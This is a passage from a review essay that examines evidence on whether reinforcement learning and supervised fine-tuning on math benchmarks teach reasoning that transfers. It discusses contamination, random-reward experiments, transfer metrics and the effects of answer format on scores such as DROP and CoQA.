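Access to the test questions made almost no difference. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a good score on unseen questions from the same benchmark no longer shows that an RL model generalises.

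A simpler reading is that this kind of RL memorises poorly. The model never sees a worked solution, and if all five of its attempts at a question are wrong, the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. Even after RL on the MATH test questions, the model got a quarter of them wrong. The small gap suggests that a leak at this stage of training would inflate a score very little. The gap doesn't show how far the skill extends beyond the benchmark.

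Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the test set gave a larger gap, 35% on MATH for the 7B model. But both SFT runs lowered the model's score from its initial 68.8%, to 64.2% after training on the test questions and to 42.0% after training on the training questions with worked solutions. The gap therefore reflects both memorisation and damage from the training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran three stress tests on RL models, one of which varied the difficulty of the training problems. They sorted problems into five levels and trained a separate model on each. On a test balanced across the levels, the 3B model averaged 69.0% before training, 72.0% after training on the easiest level and 78.5% after training on the hardest. The difference between the easiest-trained and hardest-trained 7B models was only 2.5 points. Training on harder problems may transfer better, though the test seems to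 have had only about 40 questions per level.

To test the effect of distance from the training data, they used RL to train a model on 2,000 similar problems, then tested it on five groups of 80 problems, ordered from most to least similar to the training set. Accuracy rose by 17.5 points on the nearest group and fell by 2.5 on the farthest. That fall is only two problems out of 80, so it is weak evidence for their claim that narrow training can do harm. The results more solidly show that the gain was mostly limited to similar problems. The distances are approximate, because they come from a two-dimensional map that can distort how far apart problems are.

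Finally, Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced a familiar rule with a false one that the model had to follow. In one problem, a car travels 120 km in 2 hours, and speed is defined as time divided by distance. The required answer is 2/120 = 1/60, but the model answered 60. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on these. They report no score for the model before RL, so the test can't show whether RL made it more likely to ignore a new rule.

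### Random rewards on MATH-500

They also argued that leaked questions in pretraining can't explain their results, because the RL models clearly beat the models they started from. But other experiments with Qwen2.5 show that RL can raise a score a great deal without any information about which answers are right, so a gain over the starting model doesn't rule out leakage.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with five different rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

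| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards, but failed to help most models from other families. On AIME 2025, which came out after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

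Shao and colleagues suggest that RL strengthened a useful habit. Qwen often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, the change would have raised the score from

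$$0.65 \times 60.9 + 0.35 \times 28.0 \approx 49.4$$

to

$$0.90 \times 60.9 + 0.10 \times 28.0 \approx 57.6$$

That is about 8 points, so more frequent use of code can't explain the whole 21-point gain unless the answers also became more accurate.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of a detail of GRPO, the RL method they used. GRPO samples several answers to each question and raises or lowers their probabilities according to their rewards. A rule called clipping limits each change, typically to 20% of the old probability. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A word at 0.85 would have a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't limit its rise. Over many random updates, this could favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

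Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it brings out memorised answers. Their completion tests showed that Qwen2.5 could recite much of MATH-500. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, but only 2.0% of those in the newer LiveMathBench.

They also found that much of the apparent gain came from testers lowering the base model's score by putting the questions into a chat format it had not trained on. Without that format, the base model did about as well as the RL-trained one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several RL papers, and argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat its own base model prompted with a few solved examples.

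For their control with newly generated arithmetic, Wu and colleagues trained on 700 expressions with either five or ten steps and tested on 300 others. Exact matches were rare, so they gave partial credit for an output *a* close to the right answer *b*:

$$1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Only correct rewards brought steady gains, and rewarding the worse answers soon ruined the model. Wu and colleagues argue that if Qwen's strength in math explained the gains on MATH-500, random rewards should have helped here too. But Qwen is much weaker at long decimal calculations than at competition problems, so the result also fits the idea that random rewards help only where a model is already strong.

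### Gains without leaked questions

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested that idea on tasks where they found no sign of contamination. One was the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a test of reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge. Neither model could complete any of its questions from a fragment, but both often found a correct answer when allowed several attempts. They judged both models weak on another task, BBH, which is a set of multi-step reasoning problems.

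| Model and test | Before RL | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2 | 32.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |

Random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on Operation, which is good evidence that such gains don't require leaked questions. Some of the gain may again come from answer format, because rewarding wrong answers raised the score even more, to 60.8.

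Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also conclude that neither contamination nor clipping fully explains the gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, clipping affected at most 0.2% of words and word parts, and the model often improved more without it. They also found gains in a version of Llama that had been trained on another model's reasoning. This is weak evidence against contamination, though, because both the base Llama model and the model that produced the reasoning show signs, which they note, of having seen MATH-500.

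Their own explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If *n* of *G* sampled answers are correct, the expected loss compared with correct rewards is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

For 16 answers, the formula gives a loss of 4 when half are right and 1.75 when either 14 or two are right, so a small loss can't separate strong models from weak ones. The formula also doesn't explain where a gain comes from, because random rewards give correct answers no advantage on average.

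The most recent experiment controls the training more tightly. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated school math problems to compare two saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an open model. One was from the end of general pretraining, and the other was from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to add more task-focused text. Both trained on the same answers with the same coin-toss rewards. The earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 or 2.9 points on average, depending on which checkpoint had written the answers, and the later one gained 4.5 or 13.7.

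The best run of the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but this was one of 16 runs, and their average is a fairer measure. Another experiment replaced the questions with random text. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The model can't have learnt mathematics from random text and random rewards, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had. Mao and colleagues conclude that leaked questions can't fully explain such gains. The later checkpoint's advantage also suggests that training on the test task may provide the ability that random rewards then bring out.

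Some evidence still supports contamination as an explanation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B, and only a marginal gain from spurious rewards on LiveMathBench. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards in RL, calls the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping. Leaked questions probably account for some of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they don't easily explain the Operation and OLMo results.

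Whichever explanation is right, a large benchmark gain after RL is not enough to show that a model learnt to reason better from its rewards. Comparing that gain with the gain from a control run with random rewards gives a better estimate of how much the correct rewards contributed. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, correct rewards added 29.1 points and random rewards added 21.4, so only about 8 points depended on rewarding the right answers.

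### How sensitive is DROP to known hacking?

None of these experiments measured a model's reading comprehension before and after training it on a math benchmark or its task. Hasan and colleagues came closest because they used NarrativeQA, which tests the understanding of stories, but they compared their cheating models with other models on a leaderboard, not with the same models before training. These studies therefore don't measure how sensitive DROP is to known hacking.

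The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could fine-tune copies of LLaMA-2-7B on MetaMath's data plus none, a quarter or all of GSM8K's test questions, repeated often enough for the model to memorise them. They would test the base model and each copy on DROP at several stages of training. If GSM8K scores rose with the number of leaked questions while DROP scores stayed the same, a good DROP score would not be evidence against contamination. Researchers could also train copies on either one or 26 variants of each training question, keeping the total number of examples the same, to test whether training on near-copies lowers DROP scores at all.

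## Transfer from math training to tasks outside math

The DROP test compared a few math models on one reading task and left out their base model. Later studies cover many more models and tasks, and compare each model with the one its developers started from. In these studies, math training often greatly raises or lowers scores on unrelated tasks. It is hard to tell whether these score changes come from changes in the model's abilities or only in the way it answers.

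### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models that had gone through SFT or RL to improve their reasoning. They used twelve benchmarks in three groups:

- **Math:** MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.
- **Other reasoning:** GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), ACPBench (planning) and HeadQA (medical exams).
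- **Non-reasoning:** CoQA (a conversation of questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts), IFEval (following exact instructions) and HaluEval (telling facts from made-up claims).

CoQA is the only standard reading-comprehension test among them and the closest to DROP, though it isn't a test of arithmetic.

Huan and colleagues average the model's relative gains within each group. If a group has *n* benchmarks, and the score on benchmark *i* is *s*ᵢ for the starting model and *t*ᵢ for the trained one, the average gain is

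$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{t_i}{s_i} - 1\right)$$

The Transferability Index divides the gain outside math by the gain in math:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{G_{\text{non}}}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

TI_other does the same for the other reasoning tasks. If the model improved at math, a positive index means it also improved elsewhere, and a negative one means it got worse there.

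For example, one model that they trained by RL improved its scores on the four math tests by 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%, and on the four non-reasoning tests by 182%, 9%, 1% and 14%. The averages are 1.759 and 0.516, so

$$\text{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{0.516}{1.759} \approx 29.3$$

Most of this comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the index would be 4.6.

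The index is very sensitive to low starting scores, so it's safer to look at the scores themselves. An RL version of Qwen2.5-1.5B has a TI_non of 104.5, as if its math gain had carried over in full. But its CoQA score rose only from 0.3 to 1.3 and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, and its scores on the other two tests fell slightly. The starting model also scored zero on both AIME exams, so the relative gain there is undefined, and the published figure matches a calculation that leaves them out.

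### Teaching the same math by SFT and by RL

Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 math problems in separate SFT and RL runs. For SFT, the larger Qwen3-32B generated the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. One SFT run used solutions generated in Qwen3-32B's thinking mode, which produces a long deliberation before the answer, and another used solutions generated with that mode off. For RL, the 14B model generated its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers.

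| Benchmark | Base | SFT, thinking | SFT, no thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
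| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model improved on all twelve tests. The SFT model trained on thinking-mode solutions nearly matched it on three of the four math tests but got worse on every non-reasoning test. Huan and colleagues conclude that RL generalises well, while SFT often makes a model lose general abilities.

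They support this by measuring how far each kind of training moved the model from its starting point. Their measure, KL divergence, compares the probabilities two models give to the next word and is zero if they agree completely. On IFEval prompts, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained without thinking. A likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own sentences, which already have a fairly high probability, while SFT trains it to imitate another model. But the SFT run also used a learning rate 50 times as high, so larger training steps may have caused some of the extra movement.

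A low score in the table doesn't have to mean that the model lost an ability. The official Qwen3-14B model can answer with or without thinking first, and Huan and colleagues tested it both ways:

| Official Qwen3-14B | CoQA | MC-TACO | IFEval | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 2.6 | 66.1 | 42.9 | 5.5 |
| Without thinking | 44.1 | 74.9 | 90.5 | 70.7 |

The weights are the same in both rows, so forgetting can't explain a 41-point difference on CoQA. The thinking text probably interfered with scoring or left no room for the answer. Each HaluEval question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% means the SFT model hardly ever gave an answer the scorer could use. Huan and colleagues ran these tests with the EleutherAI Harness, the same program that produced the faulty DROP scores on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

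In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets and told the model to repeat the request before answering. The RL model repeated the request and wrote an ordinary email. The SFT model deliberated about the instructions for thousands of repetitive tokens and never wrote the email. That is a real failure for a user, but it doesn't show that the model had forgotten how to write an email.

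Answer format may also explain some of the gains. The base model scored 10.7 on ACPBench, lower than guessing would score on most multiple-choice tests, while all three trained models scored between 65 and 70. The simplest explanation is that each of the three kinds of training taught the model to answer in the expected format. Part of the RL model's gain on CoQA may have the same cause.

ACPBench also distorts the index for other reasoning (TI_other). Huan and colleagues report values of 79.6 for the RL model and 68.6 for the SFT model with thinking, but the scores in their table give about 84 and 86. Without ACPBench, the values are about 15 for RL and zero for SFT, so RL again has a clear advantage. The SFT model without thinking has by far the highest TI_other of the three, 741.5, mainly because its math gain was small.

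### Models from other developers

The pattern looks even clearer among the models that other developers trained and the pairs built from them. All nine SFT models have a negative TI_non, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models have a positive one.

But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, while all the RL models started from base models. Instruction-tuned models can lose more because they start with higher scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 64.6 on HaluEval and 80.0 on IFEval, compared with 17.2 and 47.4 for the base version. RL can evidently damage instruction-following too. DAPO-Qwen-32B, the RL model with a negative index, started from a base model with an unusually high IFEval score, which fell from 83.8 to 59.8.

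Another pair of models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and trained on the same questions from mathematics, chemistry, business and other subjects. TI_non is 38.9 for the RL version, General-Reasoner, and −56.6 for the SFT version. That supports the case for RL, but the RL version's score still fell from 10.0 to 4.8 on CoQA, the reading-comprehension test, and from 67.7 to 51.2 on MC-TACO. Its average is positive because its HaluEval score rose by 20 points. Testing on CoQA alone would have led to the conclusion that RL did harm.

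### Short solutions and pretraining on math text

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, compared five kinds of math training. In one experiment, they trained Mistral-7B on a mixture of MetaMath's training examples and ordinary conversations, and compared it with a control copy trained on the conversations alone.

The conversations were added because a model can lose the ability to follow other kinds of instructions when its last stage of training consists of hundreds of thousands of math examples. The original MetaMath models were trained without such conversations, so their DROP scores may understate their abilities.

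Zhou and colleagues also tested continued pretraining, in which a base model is trained on a large amount of mathematical text before any fine-tuning. DeepSeekMath was made this way from the programming model DeepSeek-Coder. The researchers trained both models on the same conversations.

| Test | Mistral-7B, no math | Mistral-7B with MetaMath data | DeepSeek-Coder | DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
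| GSM8K | 40.7 | 72.4 | 48.8 | 66.7 |
| DocMath (financial documents) | 11.3 | 13.0 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 4.8 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| LogiQA (logic questions on short texts) | 37.0 | 34.9 | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| ProofWriter (deduction from stated rules) | 32.5 | 32.8 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 25.3 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 54.0 | 52.6 | 47.5 | 54.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.8 | 72.9 | 64.5 | 63.5 |
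| ARC-Challenge | 54.1 | 52.7 | 40.1 | 46.1 |
| BBH | 55.3 | 53.8 | 56.8 | 60.6 |

MetaMath's data lowered the score on six of the eight general reasoning tests (the rows from ZebraLogic down). The losses are only 1.4 to 2.9 points, and some could be due to chance, but most of the eight scores fell. A second model, which learnt to solve math problems by writing short programs, also lost points on six of the eight tests.

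DocMath is the most relevant test here because, like DROP, it requires a model to find numbers in a text and calculate with them. Training on MetaMath's data raised Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 31.7 points but its DocMath score by only 1.7. Both copies of the model had the same conversation training, so this is closer to the comparison that the DROP experiment lacked. But DocMath's documents are long, specialised and full of tables, so a model could improve on DROP's simpler questions without improving much on DocMath.

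Continued pretraining improved DeepSeekMath's scores on six of the eight general tests, with gains of 6 to 7 points on the science questions in MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that mathematical web pages cover a wider range of topics than MetaMath's questions do. But Rho-Math, a version of Mistral-7B trained further on math text, improved on only four of the eight and lost about 4 or 5 points on each of GPQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. DeepSeekMath may have gained more because it started as a programming model and had more to learn from ordinary text.

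### Long solutions

SFT on long solutions had a very different effect. LIMO and s1.1 are versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on only 817 and 1,000 examples, respectively, with long solutions that include checks and corrections. LIMO's examples are all math, while s1.1's include a few on other subjects. To test whether length mattered, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the s1.1 solutions to an average of 419 tokens and trained another copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens per answer in brackets.

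| Test | Starting model | LIMO | s1.1 | s1.1 with shortened solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 82.7 (496) | 89.3 (2,012) | 90.2 (2,942) | 81.3 (392) |
| LogiQA | 65.4 (414) | 73.1 (2,303) | 73.9 (3,854) | 59.6 (208) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0 (443) | 55.1 (3,990) | 60.6 (4,318) | 53.5 (312) |
| ARC-Challenge | 93.3 (254) | 95.9 (892) | 95.4 (1,856) | 80.6 (172) |
| ZebraLogic | 26.4 (683) | 44.5 (2,710) | 37.0 (2,971) | 21.1 (529) |
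| CRUX (predicting what code does) | 69.3 (167) | 77.5 (2,390) | 65.9 (2,359) | 52.1 (307) |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 87.2 (173) | 88.4 (228) | 87.8 (295) | 85.4 (226) |

LIMO improved on all six tests outside math and wrote longer answers on each. The s1.1 recipe lowered the score on five of the six when it used shortened solutions to the same questions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that long math solutions switch on a "long reasoning mode" that also helps in other subjects.

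Answer length alone doesn't explain the scores. LIMO and s1.1 wrote CRUX answers of almost the same length, but LIMO scored 11.6 points higher. The copy trained on shortened solutions wrote longer CRUX answers than the starting model but scored 17 points lower. GPT-4o's rewriting also changed the solutions' style and presumably removed much of the self-checking, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effects of those changes.

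These gains also depend on the choice of test. Huan and colleagues tested the same two models on four non-reasoning benchmarks, and LIMO lost between 1.5 and 6.3 points on each. The s1.1 model fell from 79.1 to 52.8 on IFEval and from 9.4 to 0.2 on CoQA. A habit that helps a model with logic puzzles can sharply lower its score on a test that expects a short reply.

RL can improve scores without making answers longer. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of the base model Qwen2.5-32B trained with RL on math. Its ARC-Challenge score rose from 79.7 to 92.2 with shorter answers, and its HumanEval score rose from 79.8 to 91.4 with answers less than half as long. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B scores 93.3 and 87.2 on the same tests. RL on math may therefore have taught the base model to give a clear answer and stop, which ordinary instruction tuning also does.

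### Whether longer answers count as a transferred skill

LIMO solves more logic puzzles, but its answers are longer. The reason for the improvement hardly matters to someone choosing a model, but to judge whether math training improves reasoning, we need to know how the model uses the extra words.

Math training arguably teaches a skill that transfers to other tasks. In one LogiQA example, LIMO rechecked its intermediate steps, tried other approaches and reached the right answer despite some mistakes along the way. The model before fine-tuning followed a single line of reasoning and got the question wrong. Math practice ought to teach a model to check its work, which is useful in other subjects too.

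On the other hand, 817 examples are unlikely to have taught a 32-billion-parameter model much new logic. They more likely led it to make fuller use of abilities it already had, and long answers to history or law questions might have done the same. Researchers could test this by training another copy of the starting model on equally long solutions to non-math questions. LIMO used 5.6 times as many tokens as the starting model on LogiQA, so they could also have the starting model answer each question five times and take a majority vote. If either approach reached LIMO's 73.1%, there would be little reason to attribute the gain to the math.

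A smaller experiment shows why such controls are necessary. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on one dataset at a time, using LoRA and 10,000 examples. A larger model judged the answers.

| Training data | GSM8K | Goat (arithmetic, including large numbers) | Flipkart (sentiment of product reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|
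| None | 9.8 | 6.4 | 63.6 |
| MetaMath | 45.0 | 5.4 | 46.1 |
| Goat | 13.4 | 24.7 | 57.9 |
| Programming problems | 19.2 | 8.5 | 70.9 |
| Flipkart | 14.6 | 6.0 | 92.7 |

Training on product reviews raised the GSM8K score by 4.8 points, nearly four standard errors, although deciding whether a customer liked a product involves no math. Programming problems helped more than the arithmetic problems in Goat. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the programming answers are closer in length to GSM8K solutions, while Goat's are much shorter. They regard answer length as a trait that carries over between tasks. Answer length can't easily explain the effect of the reviews, so other traits probably carry over too.

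Training that contains no word problems can therefore raise scores on a number test by 5 or 10 points. MetaMath's gain on GSM8K is much larger and needs another explanation, but many differences between models in transfer tests are only about 5 or 10 points.

### RL on math in models of different sizes

The case for RL looks weaker in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used RL to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 math problems, repeating each set-up three times. Scores improved on math tests from other sources, including GSM8K and AIME 2024. Outside math, scores barely changed on HumanEval and on science questions from SuperGPQA, and some of the larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles. The researchers suggest that intensive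 math training may damage other kinds of reasoning.

This seems to contradict the large HumanEval gain that Zhou and colleagues found, even though both groups tested Qwen2.5 models after RL on math. The prompts may explain some of the difference. Tan and colleagues told the models exactly how to write the program or lay out the puzzle's solution, which may have left less for RL to improve. If so, the larger gain came mostly from changes in the form of the answers. The two groups also used different training problems, and Tan and colleagues report results at many stages of training, not only at the start and end.

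The losses on logic puzzles are not conclusive either. With only 200 puzzles, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points in a single run. The models had to present their solutions as a structured table, and Tan and colleagues limited the output to 4,096 tokens. A model that had learnt to reason at greater length might have run out of tokens or put the right solution in the wrong format. Average answer lengths and the share of unreadable answers would help show whether either happened.

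### How much supervised fine-tuning forgets

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the damage from SFT depends heavily on how much of it a model gets. In *MathAgent*, Yu, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B separately on five math datasets of about 1,000 examples each. The same larger model wrote all the solutions. Scores on BBH, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, never fell by more than 2.4 points. Three of the five datasets raised the HumanEval score by up to 3.6 points, which is only six of its 164 problems.

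At the other extreme, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models on about 100 billion tokens of either math or programming solutions. The results for the 14B models were:

| Model | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, strict answer format | 13.6 | 5.8 |
| Base model, any recognisable answer | 56.5 | 8.8 |
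| Fine-tuned on math | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned on programming | 0.1 | 60.3 |

Hassid and colleagues take this as evidence that training on a single subject doesn't produce general reasoning. But the programming model did far worse at math than the base model, which a failure to transfer alone doesn't explain. Either it lost nearly all of its math ability, or it answered in a form that the scorer rejected. A model trained only on programming questions may well respond to a math problem with a program. Hassid and colleagues don't state whether they accepted any recognisable answer in these tests. Reading a few dozen outputs would probably show which explanation is right.

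Their training data consisted of long solutions by reasoning models, like LIMO's, but it had 3.2 million math examples instead of 817. Training on long solutions therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. Training on hundreds of examples may change a model's habits and leave most of its abilities intact, while training on millions may leave it able to do only one thing.

Hassid and colleagues also ran the same fine-tuning on models that had random weights instead of pretrained ones. The 14B version scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and 0.0% on LiveCodeBench. The developers of the training data had removed questions that closely resembled the benchmarks, so leaked questions probably don't explain the high math score. A model can evidently become good at competition math through training on that task alone, without the general knowledge of language and the world that pretraining provides.

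These results weaken the simple contrast between SFT and RL but don't remove it. In the Qwen3-14B experiment, which used the same base model and questions for both methods, the RL model scored higher than both SFT models on eleven of the twelve tests and stayed much closer to the base model. But small amounts of SFT cause little forgetting, LIMO improved on every general reasoning test that Zhou and colleagues gave it, and Tan and colleagues found that RL on math had almost no benefit outside math.

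There is fairly good evidence that RL preserves a model's existing abilities, but weaker evidence that it teaches reasoning that transfers to other subjects, because so many of the gains could come from the form of the answers. A fairer comparison would try several learning rates for each method, compare the models at the same math score, and grade every response with a program that can find the answer inside a long text.

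### Explaining a rise or fall on DROP

Most of these alternative explanations apply to DROP as well. Its answers are short and its scorer is strict, so it has more in common with CoQA than with a logic puzzle. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on math and its DROP score changes:

| Change in score | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | The model has become worse at reading | Test it on questions whose answer is printed in the passage |
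| Fall | It can answer, but in a form the scorer rejects | Extract the final answers by hand from a sample, or ask for the answer alone |
| Fall | It runs out of room before it answers | Count unfinished outputs and raise the limit |
| Rise | It reasons better with numbers | Look for a larger gain on questions that need a calculation |
| Rise | It writes longer answers | Give the base model the same budget of words |
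| Rise | It has learnt to give a clear answer and stop | Compare it with a copy trained on conversations without math |

None of the three causes of a fall in non-math scores would mean that the math gains were fake. The model trained on thinking-mode solutions scored 85.0 on MATH-500 and 1.7 on CoQA, but the CoQA score doesn't indicate whether the model had memorised MATH-500.

A rise in score needs equally careful interpretation. Running Zhou and colleagues' two copies of Mistral-7B on DROP would take little compute and would better estimate the effect of MetaMath's data on numerical reading than the original test did, because it would separate the effect of math practice from that of generally tidier answers.
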